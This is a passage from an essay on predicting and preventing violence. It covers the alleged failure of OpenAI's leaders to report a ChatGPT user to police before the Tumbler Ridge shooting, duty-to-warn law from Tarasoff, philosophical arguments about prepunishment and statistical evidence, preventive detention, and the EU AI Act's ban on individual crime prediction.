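In a well-known case of wrong referral from 2021, a San Francisco father photographed his small son's infected genitals for a doctor, and Google's software flagged the pictures as abuse. Police investigated him and found he had done nothing wrong, but Google still refused to restore his account.

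Companies could publish much better evidence than they do. When the police act on a referral, nobody can tell whether an attack would have happened without it, but officers can record whether they found a weapon, a plan or a frightened relative. A count of those findings would show how often referrals are sound. OpenAI could also say how many other accounts it closed in 2025 for similar conversations. Its failure to report the attacker's account looks much worse if there were five others than if there were 5,000.

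### British Columbia's lawsuit

British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) about the attacker's account and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," the province's lawyers wrote. No court has tested these allegations. The province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026).

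Survivors and families had already brought 37 similar cases, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of them, arguing that a court in British Columbia should hear them because many witnesses and records are there. It also argued that the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, answered that OpenAI had decided in the United States not to report. In reply to the province's suit, the company called the shooting an "unspeakable tragedy" and said it would keep working with governments and the police.

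Sharma has also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that someone is accountable for what AI systems do (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). She made the request after an American magazine published parts of Van Rootselaar's conversations. The federal government said the article raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, 2026).

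OpenAI had wanted to keep the full records confidential. In December a federal judge ordered their release with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). Outsiders may then be able to judge whether the reviewers missed a plan, though unlike the reviewers they will know that an attack followed.

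### A duty to warn

The usual model for a legal duty comes from a 1969 murder in California. Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, thought he was rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later he killed her.

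In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they conclude, or by the standards of their profession should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. The American Psychiatric Association objected that its members couldn't forecast violence reliably, an objection it repeated in *Barefoot*. The court replied that the psychologist in this case had foreseen the killing. Justice Stanley Mosk agreed with the result for that reason alone, and would have limited the duty to therapists who had predicted violence themselves.

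Mosk's distinction matters for OpenAI. If its reviewers urged the company to call the police, they came close to predicting violence themselves. If they saw no sign of a plan, the claim against the company has to be that they should have seen one. In a separate case about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The argument that it couldn't have known is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where staff had read the conversations.

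Supporters of a duty to refer users can fairly say that OpenAI already reads the messages it flags, so a referral adds little intrusion. Banning a dangerous user without a referral may be the worst available response, because the company can no longer see what the person writes and nobody else begins to investigate. A company also loses little from an attack unless the law makes it pay.

But a therapist has a few dozen patients and can question each of them, while OpenAI has over a billion users and knows them mostly through what they type. The *Tarasoff* duty also depends on the special relationship between therapist and patient, and it is far from clear that a court would find one between a company and its users.

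The duty is also narrower than some of its supporters suppose. In 1980 the same court considered the case of a boy in county custody who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood. The county let him go home without warning anyone, and within a day he killed a five-year-old who lived a few doors away. The court found no duty to warn, because he hadn't threatened an identifiable victim. Since 1985 a California statute has made therapists liable only if a patient has communicated a serious threat against a victim who can reasonably be identified. OpenAI's current rule is already looser than that, and if O'Leary's description of the June 2025 conversations is right, a law copied from the statute might not have required OpenAI to call anyone.

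Canada's Supreme Court took a slightly broader view in *Smith v. Jones* (1999). The case concerned a man who had told a psychiatrist that he planned to kill prostitutes in one part of Vancouver. The court held that public safety can override even lawyer-client confidentiality if there is a clear and imminent risk of death or serious harm to an identifiable person or group. The pupils of a particular school would probably count as such a group.

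### Fiction, distress and dark thoughts

A broader duty to report would encourage companies to refer nearly everyone they flag, because a court can punish a company for failing to report an attacker, while the thousands of harmless people it reports will rarely sue. In the example, referring nearly everyone would mean 12,000 mistaken referrals a year.

Many of those people would be novelists, gamers or teenagers showing off. Others would be describing violent thoughts, which are far more common than violent acts. When the psychologists Douglas Kenrick and Virgil Sheets asked American students in 1993 whether they had ever fantasised about killing someone, most said yes. Some people are horrified by their own violent thoughts, and a visit from the police would be very unlikely to help them.

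Mass reporting might make attacks harder to prevent. Justice William Clark, dissenting in *Tarasoff*, warned that patients would stop confiding in therapists and that more violence would follow. The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that homicides rose by about 5% in states that required therapists to warn about dangerous patients. The estimate is weak evidence because states differ in many other ways, but it is consistent with Clark's prediction. Chatbot users could also stop mentioning what troubles them, and those with a real plan have the most reason to keep quiet.

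The case for compulsory reporting is therefore strong only for explicit threats against identifiable people. For messages that are alarming but contain no plan, it makes more sense to allow companies to refer users to the police than to require it, provided that the police begin by talking to the user and that someone keeps count of what the police find.

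## The motorist fined in advance and the European ban: whether a forecast is enough to act on

Reporting every alarming ChatGPT user to the police is hard to justify, mainly because most of them would never hurt anyone. Philosophers have asked what would be fair if a forecast were certain to come true. They debate prepunishment, the punishment of someone for an offence before they commit it.

The debate began in 1992 with an example by Christopher New, of the University of Hong Kong, which Futility Closet's *Speeding Indeed* (2025) retells. Algy, an Alaskan motorist, intends to break the speed limit at 10:31 tomorrow morning on a remote road. Radar covers the road, but the police will need several hours to get there. Algy radios Ben, a traffic policeman, and offers to pay the fine if Ben issues the ticket today. If Ben waits, Algy will flee the country. Both men know that Algy will speed.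 Ben writes a ticket with tomorrow's date and cashes Algy's cheque, and the next morning Algy speeds as planned.

New suggested that Ben had done nothing wrong. Perhaps the only reason we don't punish people in advance is that we seldom know what they will do, not that it would be unjust.

Algy is innocent when he pays, but New pointed out that "innocent" is ambiguous. It can describe someone who never commits the offence, whom it is plainly unjust to punish, or someone who hasn't committed it yet. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Ethics of Prepunishment (Part One)* (2012) explains his comparison with buying a television, which a customer can pay for before or after delivery. Retributivists believe that punishment should balance the wrong a person has done, much as the payment balances the delivery, and New saw nothing in their theory that requires the wrong to come first.

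His argument works only if the offence takes place. If Ben locked Algy up until noon, Algy couldn't speed at 10:31, and the punishment would have no offence to balance. New accepted this limit, so his argument doesn't support the camps in Dick's story, which hold people for murders that never happen.

Algy also makes the case easier by announcing his plan, so Ben can detect his intention instead of forecasting it. New denied that this mattered, because the ticket is for speeding, not for planning to speed. *Compatibilist Objections to Prepunishment* (Lake, 2010) considers a version in which Algy has no idea that he will speed tomorrow, but Ben somehow knows it. Algy will still deserve the fine and will still escape it unless he pays today, so New's reasons apply just as well.

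In *The time to punish and the problem of moral luck*, Daniel Statman (1997) explained why. Moral luck is the idea that how much blame people deserve can depend on things outside their control. Suppose two men shoot at their enemies, and a passing bird stops one of the bullets. Someone who rejects moral luck blames both men equally, because they differ only in their luck. Statman argued that New's position depends on rejecting moral luck, and that New should therefore also have allowed punishment before any intention forms, since a bad character would be enough for blame. Most people would not fine a motorist for having a character that leads to speeding, so Statman's point also gives them a reason to doubt New's argument.

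### The chance to stay innocent

Saul Smilansky replied to New in 1994 that Algy can still decide not to speed, even at the last minute. Kaiserman's *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?* quotes Smilansky's phrase for this, a "window of moral opportunity". By fining Algy today, Ben fails to respect him as someone capable of doing the right thing. After the offence, the window has closed and Algy can't take back what he did.

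New answered in 1995 that waiting would be "no more than an empty gesture" if Ben knows that Algy won't change his mind. Ben recognises how Algy will choose without denying that he can choose. *The Ethics of Pre-Punishment (Part Two)* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2012) adds that, in New's view, taking Algy at his word may show him more respect than expecting him to lose his nerve.

Kaiserman sides with New and imagines that Algy owns a time machine. Algy could go back and burn his car before last week's speeding, but he won't. Nobody would say that Ben must therefore leave last week's offence unpunished. If a chance to prevent a past offence doesn't protect Algy from punishment when he certainly won't take it, Smilansky needs to explain why the same kind of chance to prevent a future offence should protect him.

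New has the stronger argument here, as long as Ben really knows the offence will happen. But waiting does matter with the forecasts that courts use, because many of the people flagged would stay innocent. If 3% of defendants go on to be violent, that would be true of about 88% of those flagged by COMPAS's violence score.

Lake also objects that paying in advance looks like buying permission. Algy might happily hand over his cheque and feel entitled to speed. Kaiserman avoids this by changing the punishment to a night in jail against Algy's will, and says that punishing an offence beforehand doesn't make it permissible, any more than punishing it afterwards does.

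It is also unclear whom prepunishment would deter, since a man about to shoot can tell that nobody has punished him in advance. Kaiserman's answer is that prepunishment can still raise the chance of punishment he faces. Suppose that the police can punish 50% of murderers afterwards, can identify another 20% only beforehand, and never catch the other 30%. Without prepunishment, a would-be murderer faces a 50% chance of punishment. With it, the chance is 70% when he first considers the crime. Once he is about to shoot, he knows that he isn't among the 20%, so his chance of punishment is 50 out of 80, or 62.5%.

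That is still above 50%, but the police could have the same effect on him by sending everyone in the 20% a letter telling them what they are going to do. A man who hadn't received one would make the same calculation. Kaiserman thinks prepunishment would still deter people at an earlier stage, by giving them more reason to avoid bad company and parents more reason to keep their children out of trouble.

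### Smilansky and Beebee on free will

Compatibilists believe that people can act freely and deserve blame even if determinism is true. In *Determinism and prepunishment* (2007), Smilansky argued that they have no principled objection to prepunishment. If determinism is true and Ben can predict everything, it is already settled that Algy will speed and will deserve the fine, so a compatibilist has no reason to wait. Yet nearly everyone feels that Ben should wait. Compatibilists usually claim that determinism leaves ordinary morality unchanged, and Smilansky took this case to show that they are wrong.

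*Smilansky's alleged refutation of compatibilism* (Beebee 2008) replies that Smilansky blamed determinism for a problem that foreknowledge causes. Suppose determinism is false and Algy's choice is free in the strongest sense, but Ben can travel to tomorrow, watch him speed, and come back. Ben would again know that Algy won't change his mind. Time travel may be impossible, but perfect prediction is also impossible in practice. People who reject compatibilism therefore face the same problem.

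Her reply succeeds. Compatibilists can also give a simpler answer, which Michael Robinson gave in 2010, that a person deserves punishment for a crime only if they have committed it. *Why Compatibilists cannot resist Prepunishment* (Shatsky, 2013) recounts one of Robinson's examples, in which Jones will sell his house next year and then refuse to leave. Even if this is certain, the buyer can't throw him out today, because Jones still owns the house. Shatsky objects that Robinson's principle assumes what Smilansky disputes. That is true, but New also has to assume something about desert to reach the opposite conclusion.

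Beebee also doubted that common sense is so firmly against prepunishment. British law makes it a crime to conspire to murder someone or to prepare an act of terrorism, and many people support such laws because they stop attacks. Smilansky answered that the law punishes conspirators for conspiring, and usually gives them a different sentence from the one for the crime they planned.

Greene (2022), in *The Real-Life Issue of Prepunishment*, uses attempted murder to make a stronger case. Police may arrest a man as he approaches his former wife's house with a gun, before he has hurt anyone. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, generally treats an attempt as seriously as the completed crime, but excuses anyone who freely and completely gives up the plan. Both rules make sense if the law punishes people for what they would have done. Greene accepts that they also fit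 the more usual view that the crime consists of the intention and a "substantial step" towards carrying it out.

On either view, the law requires that step before it acts. Algy hasn't taken it when he radios Ben, and someone with a high risk score may never take it.

### Knowing without preventing

Kaiserman considers a further difficulty, which matters more for serious crime. If Ben can jail Algy tonight, he could presumably keep him for another day and prevent the speeding. As long as Ben might do that, he can't know that the offence will happen, and so can't punish Algy for it. Kaiserman replies that prevention may be too harsh. Algy might be determined to speed whenever he gets out, and Ben can't reasonably jail him for life over a traffic offence.

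This works for speeding but not for murder. A decent police force that knew a man was going to kill someone tomorrow would stop him rather than punish him today and let him do it. For the most serious crimes, then, the practical choice is between preventing them and waiting, and New's argument has little bearing on that choice. Kaiserman accepts that the conditions for fair prepunishment will hardly ever arise, but still finds nothing wrong with it in principle.

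### Verdicts from statistics

Courts do not require certainty. A criminal jury needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, and a civil court needs only to find a claim more likely than not. Many philosophers still argue that a probability based on statistics alone, however high, is not enough for a verdict.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave the standard example in 1977. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 paid and the rest climbed over the fence. Nobody issued tickets and there are no witnesses. If the organiser sues a spectator picked at random, it is more likely than not (50.1%) that the spectator didn't pay. Yet nearly everyone thinks the organiser should lose. If he could win this case, he could win the same case against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

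Raising the probability doesn't remove the discomfort. *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson, 1986) describes two men who independently shoot at a hunter they both want dead. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson fires five, and a single pellet kills the hunter. The probability that it was Tice's is 95%. Both men are guilty of attempted murder, but Thomson expects readers to feel uneasy about convicting Tice of murder.

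She thinks the jury lacks evidence with the right causal connection to the fact in dispute. If a witness had seen Tice's shot hit the hunter, the hit would explain what the witness saw. The number of pellets in Tice's gun doesn't explain which one struck. Thomson compares the jury to someone who knows that a friend holds five of the 100 tickets in a lottery and announces that the friend will lose. The announcement is probably true, but the speaker doesn't know that it is. A jury that convicts on such evidence and is right has been lucky, and Thomson sympathises with the view that luck isn't a just basis for a penalty.

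Her test allows some statistical evidence. An employer's hiring figures can be good evidence of discrimination, because an intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the rejection of a particular applicant. The test also allows evidence from before the event. In Thomson's other example, an unidentified taxi causes an accident in a town where one company, Red Cab, runs six cabs in ten. If Red Cab had given its drivers a drunken party that evening, the party would be evidence against the company, because it could explain why one of its cabs later swerved across the road.

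A plan to attack a school would easily pass this test, because the plan would help cause the attack. Past convictions might pass too, if the violent temper behind a man's earlier assaults will also cause the next one. But Thomson also wants a jury to be sure that its evidence guarantees the conclusion. Martin, the invented prisoner with a 55% risk of reoffending, may have such a temper, but if it leads to new violence only about half the time, it doesn't guarantee that he will reoffend.

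In 2012, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher offered a different account in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*. They call a belief sensitive if the person would probably not have held it if it were false. If the rodeo spectator had paid, an honest witness would probably not have seen him climb the fence. But the organiser would have had almost the same numbers and would have accused him anyway.

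They thought courts should care about this because it affects people's incentives. They didn't think courts should care about it for its own sake, especially if that meant more wrong verdicts. If the organiser can win against anyone in a seat, paying for a ticket doesn't protect a spectator. People have a reason to obey the law when the verdict depends on evidence that varies with what each person does.

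The incentive argument also applies to forecasts. If Martin's score alone keeps him locked up, he gains almost nothing by deciding to behave well. A rule that detains people for making plans is better in this respect, because anyone can avoid detention by not making them.

The best defence of statistical evidence is that courts accept less reliable evidence. Kaiserman discusses an eyewitness who is right 90% of the time. If statistics are right 95% of the time, a court that admits the witness and excludes the statistics will convict more innocent people. An innocent defendant would surely prefer the method that makes fewer mistakes. Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, rejects the objections that statistical verdicts fail to treat people as unique individuals or wrongly gamble with their liberty. Every verdict carries some risk of error, and on Shaviro's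 account these objections are really about making that risk less obvious.

This is a serious problem for Thomson, because evidence with the right causal history is little consolation to an innocent prisoner. It is less of a problem for Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, because a rule that produces slightly more accurate verdicts could also lead to more crime. But the reply applies only to statistics that are very often right. No existing method can identify, with 95% reliability, people who have not yet planned any serious violence but will commit it. Even in the VRAG's highest-risk group, most of the Zurich men did not reoffend. Someone can therefore accept statistical verdicts in principle and still reject those based on current forecasts.

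### Detention without blame

Preventive detention means confining someone to stop them from doing harm. Kaiserman doesn't count it as punishment, because there is no offence to punish. The distinction matters legally because the presumption of innocence requires the state to treat people as innocent until it proves them guilty, but detaining someone as dangerous doesn't require accusing them of anything. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the detention of dangerous defendants before trial on the ground that its purpose was to protect the public, not to punish.

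A detainee may not notice the difference between preventive detention and punishment. Germany kept a man known as M. in preventive detention long after the ten-year limit that had applied when a court sentenced him. In *M. v. Germany* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights found that the conditions of his detention differed so little from ordinary prison that it was a penalty, and that extending it broke the rule against increasing penalties after the crime. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2011 that preventive detention must be clearly different from prison and must include serious efforts to help detainees win release.

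Defenders of preventive detention usually compare it with quarantine, as the philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman did in 1979. A traveller with a deadly infection has done nothing wrong, but most people agree that the state may isolate her. If the state may confine a blameless person because of a disease, it is hard to see why it may never confine someone who is equally dangerous for another reason. False alarms aren't a decisive objection either, since quarantine produces them too. In 2020 many governments confined all arriving travellers for a fortnight, although most weren't infected.

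The comparison also limits what the state may do. People in quarantine should be kept in comfort and allowed to leave as soon as they are no longer a danger. Isolation for an infection might last a fortnight, and a test can often end it sooner. No test can show that Martin has stopped being dangerous, so detention based on his score could easily last for decades.

The main objection, a version of Smilansky's, is that locking up a dangerous man because of what he will probably choose treats his choices like the course of a disease. He can decide not to attack anyone, whereas an infected traveller can't decide not to be infectious.

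The case of Mary Mallon, the New York cook known as Typhoid Mary, fits both sides of this comparison. She carried typhoid without being ill, and spread it mainly by preparing food. The city isolated her in 1907 and released her in 1910 after she agreed to give up cooking. Five years later she was cooking under a false name in a maternity hospital, where 25 people caught typhoid and two of them died. The city then confined her until her own death in 1938. It had given her a choice, and other people were harmed by what she chose. But the city confined her again because of what she had done, which is much better evidence than a forecast made before she had the choice.

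Respect for choice doesn't rule out all prevention. Lake, who rejects prepunishment, writes that if we can prevent a crime "then by all means we should", and nobody thinks the police must let a gunman reach the school door in case he changes his mind. The objection is strongest against long detention of people who haven't formed a plan. Shaw (2024), in *Expanding The Scope of The Epistemic Argument to Cover Nonpunitive Incapacitation*, discusses the principle that nobody should deliberately inflict serious harm without a highly credible moral argument for it. Philosophers have mostly used this principle against retributive punishment, but years of confinement harm a person even if the state doesn't call them punishment.

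### Article 5(1)(d)

Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans the sale and use of AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a criminal offence, if they do so based solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their behaviour, finances or movements.

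The article exempts AI that supports a human assessment of whether someone is involved in a criminal activity, provided the assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to that activity. For example, if detectives have a suspect's fingerprints from a burgled house, they may use software to search his phone records for links to the burglary, but they may not use it to identify someone as a likely burglar from his age, debts and address before they have any reason to suspect him.

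The lawmakers reasoned in the Act's preamble that, in line with the presumption of innocence, people "should always be judged on their actual behaviour". They listed characteristics that can't support a forecast by themselves, including nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car.

Strictly, the presumption of innocence concerns accusations about the past, and a forecast is not an accusation. The preamble is closer to Smilansky's and Thomson's concerns, that people should have the chance to choose and that evidence should concern what they have done. These concerns also explain why the ban has no exemption for accurate systems. Even a profile that was right 99% of the time would be illegal, but a poor forecast could be legal if it took enough account of a person's conduct.

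### What the ban lets through

The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the Act's bans in February 2025, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. According to the Commission, the Act doesn't outlaw all crime prediction. A system that also uses other information may fall outside the ban because of the word "solely", but that information has to be real, substantial and meaningful, so that police can't avoid the ban by adding a token fact. The ban generally doesn't cover forecasts about places, unless the police use them to score a particular person.

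Applied to the kinds of forecast that Americans and Canadians have tried, the article would probably work like this:

| System | Probable position under the Act |
| --- | --- |
| AI that predicts which children will offend from family and school records | Banned |
| AI that scores convicted people partly on their offences | Allowed, as "high-risk" |
| A checklist such as the VRAG, scored by hand | Not an AI system, so not covered |
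| A map of streets where burglary is likely | Outside the ban |
| AI that helps detectives examine evidence against a suspect | Allowed |

The third row is odd, because a psychologist scoring a checklist by hand may use facts that would be illegal as the sole basis for an AI forecast. Other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, still apply to the checklist.

The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and remains in force in 2026. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides to what extent it can fine its public authorities, including the police forces most likely to want such systems.

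"High-risk" systems are legal but come with duties, such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, but proposed no change to the ban on individual crime prediction.

Fair Trials, European Digital Rights and other civil liberties groups had campaigned for a much broader ban. The European Parliament voted for one in 2023. Its version didn't contain the word "solely", and it covered forecasts based on a person's location or past criminal behaviour. Governments wanted to keep more of these tools, and the final text was a compromise.

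Critics say that the compromise still allows most existing tools, since nearly all of them use criminal records as well as personal characteristics. They have a point, because adding criminal records to a system's data may make it legal without making its flags more reliable. But the broader ban would also have stopped forecasts that parole boards could use to release more people, and it would have left those decisions to judges and clinicians, whose own forecasts are often no better.

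The critics' objection to the exemption for places is harder to answer. A forecast about a street doesn't identify anyone, but officers who go there stop the people they find. Those stops go on residents' records, which another system can then use to score them individually. The Act also exempts systems used only for national security, so an agency may be able to profile people as future terrorists in a way that would be illegal for police trying to predict burglars.
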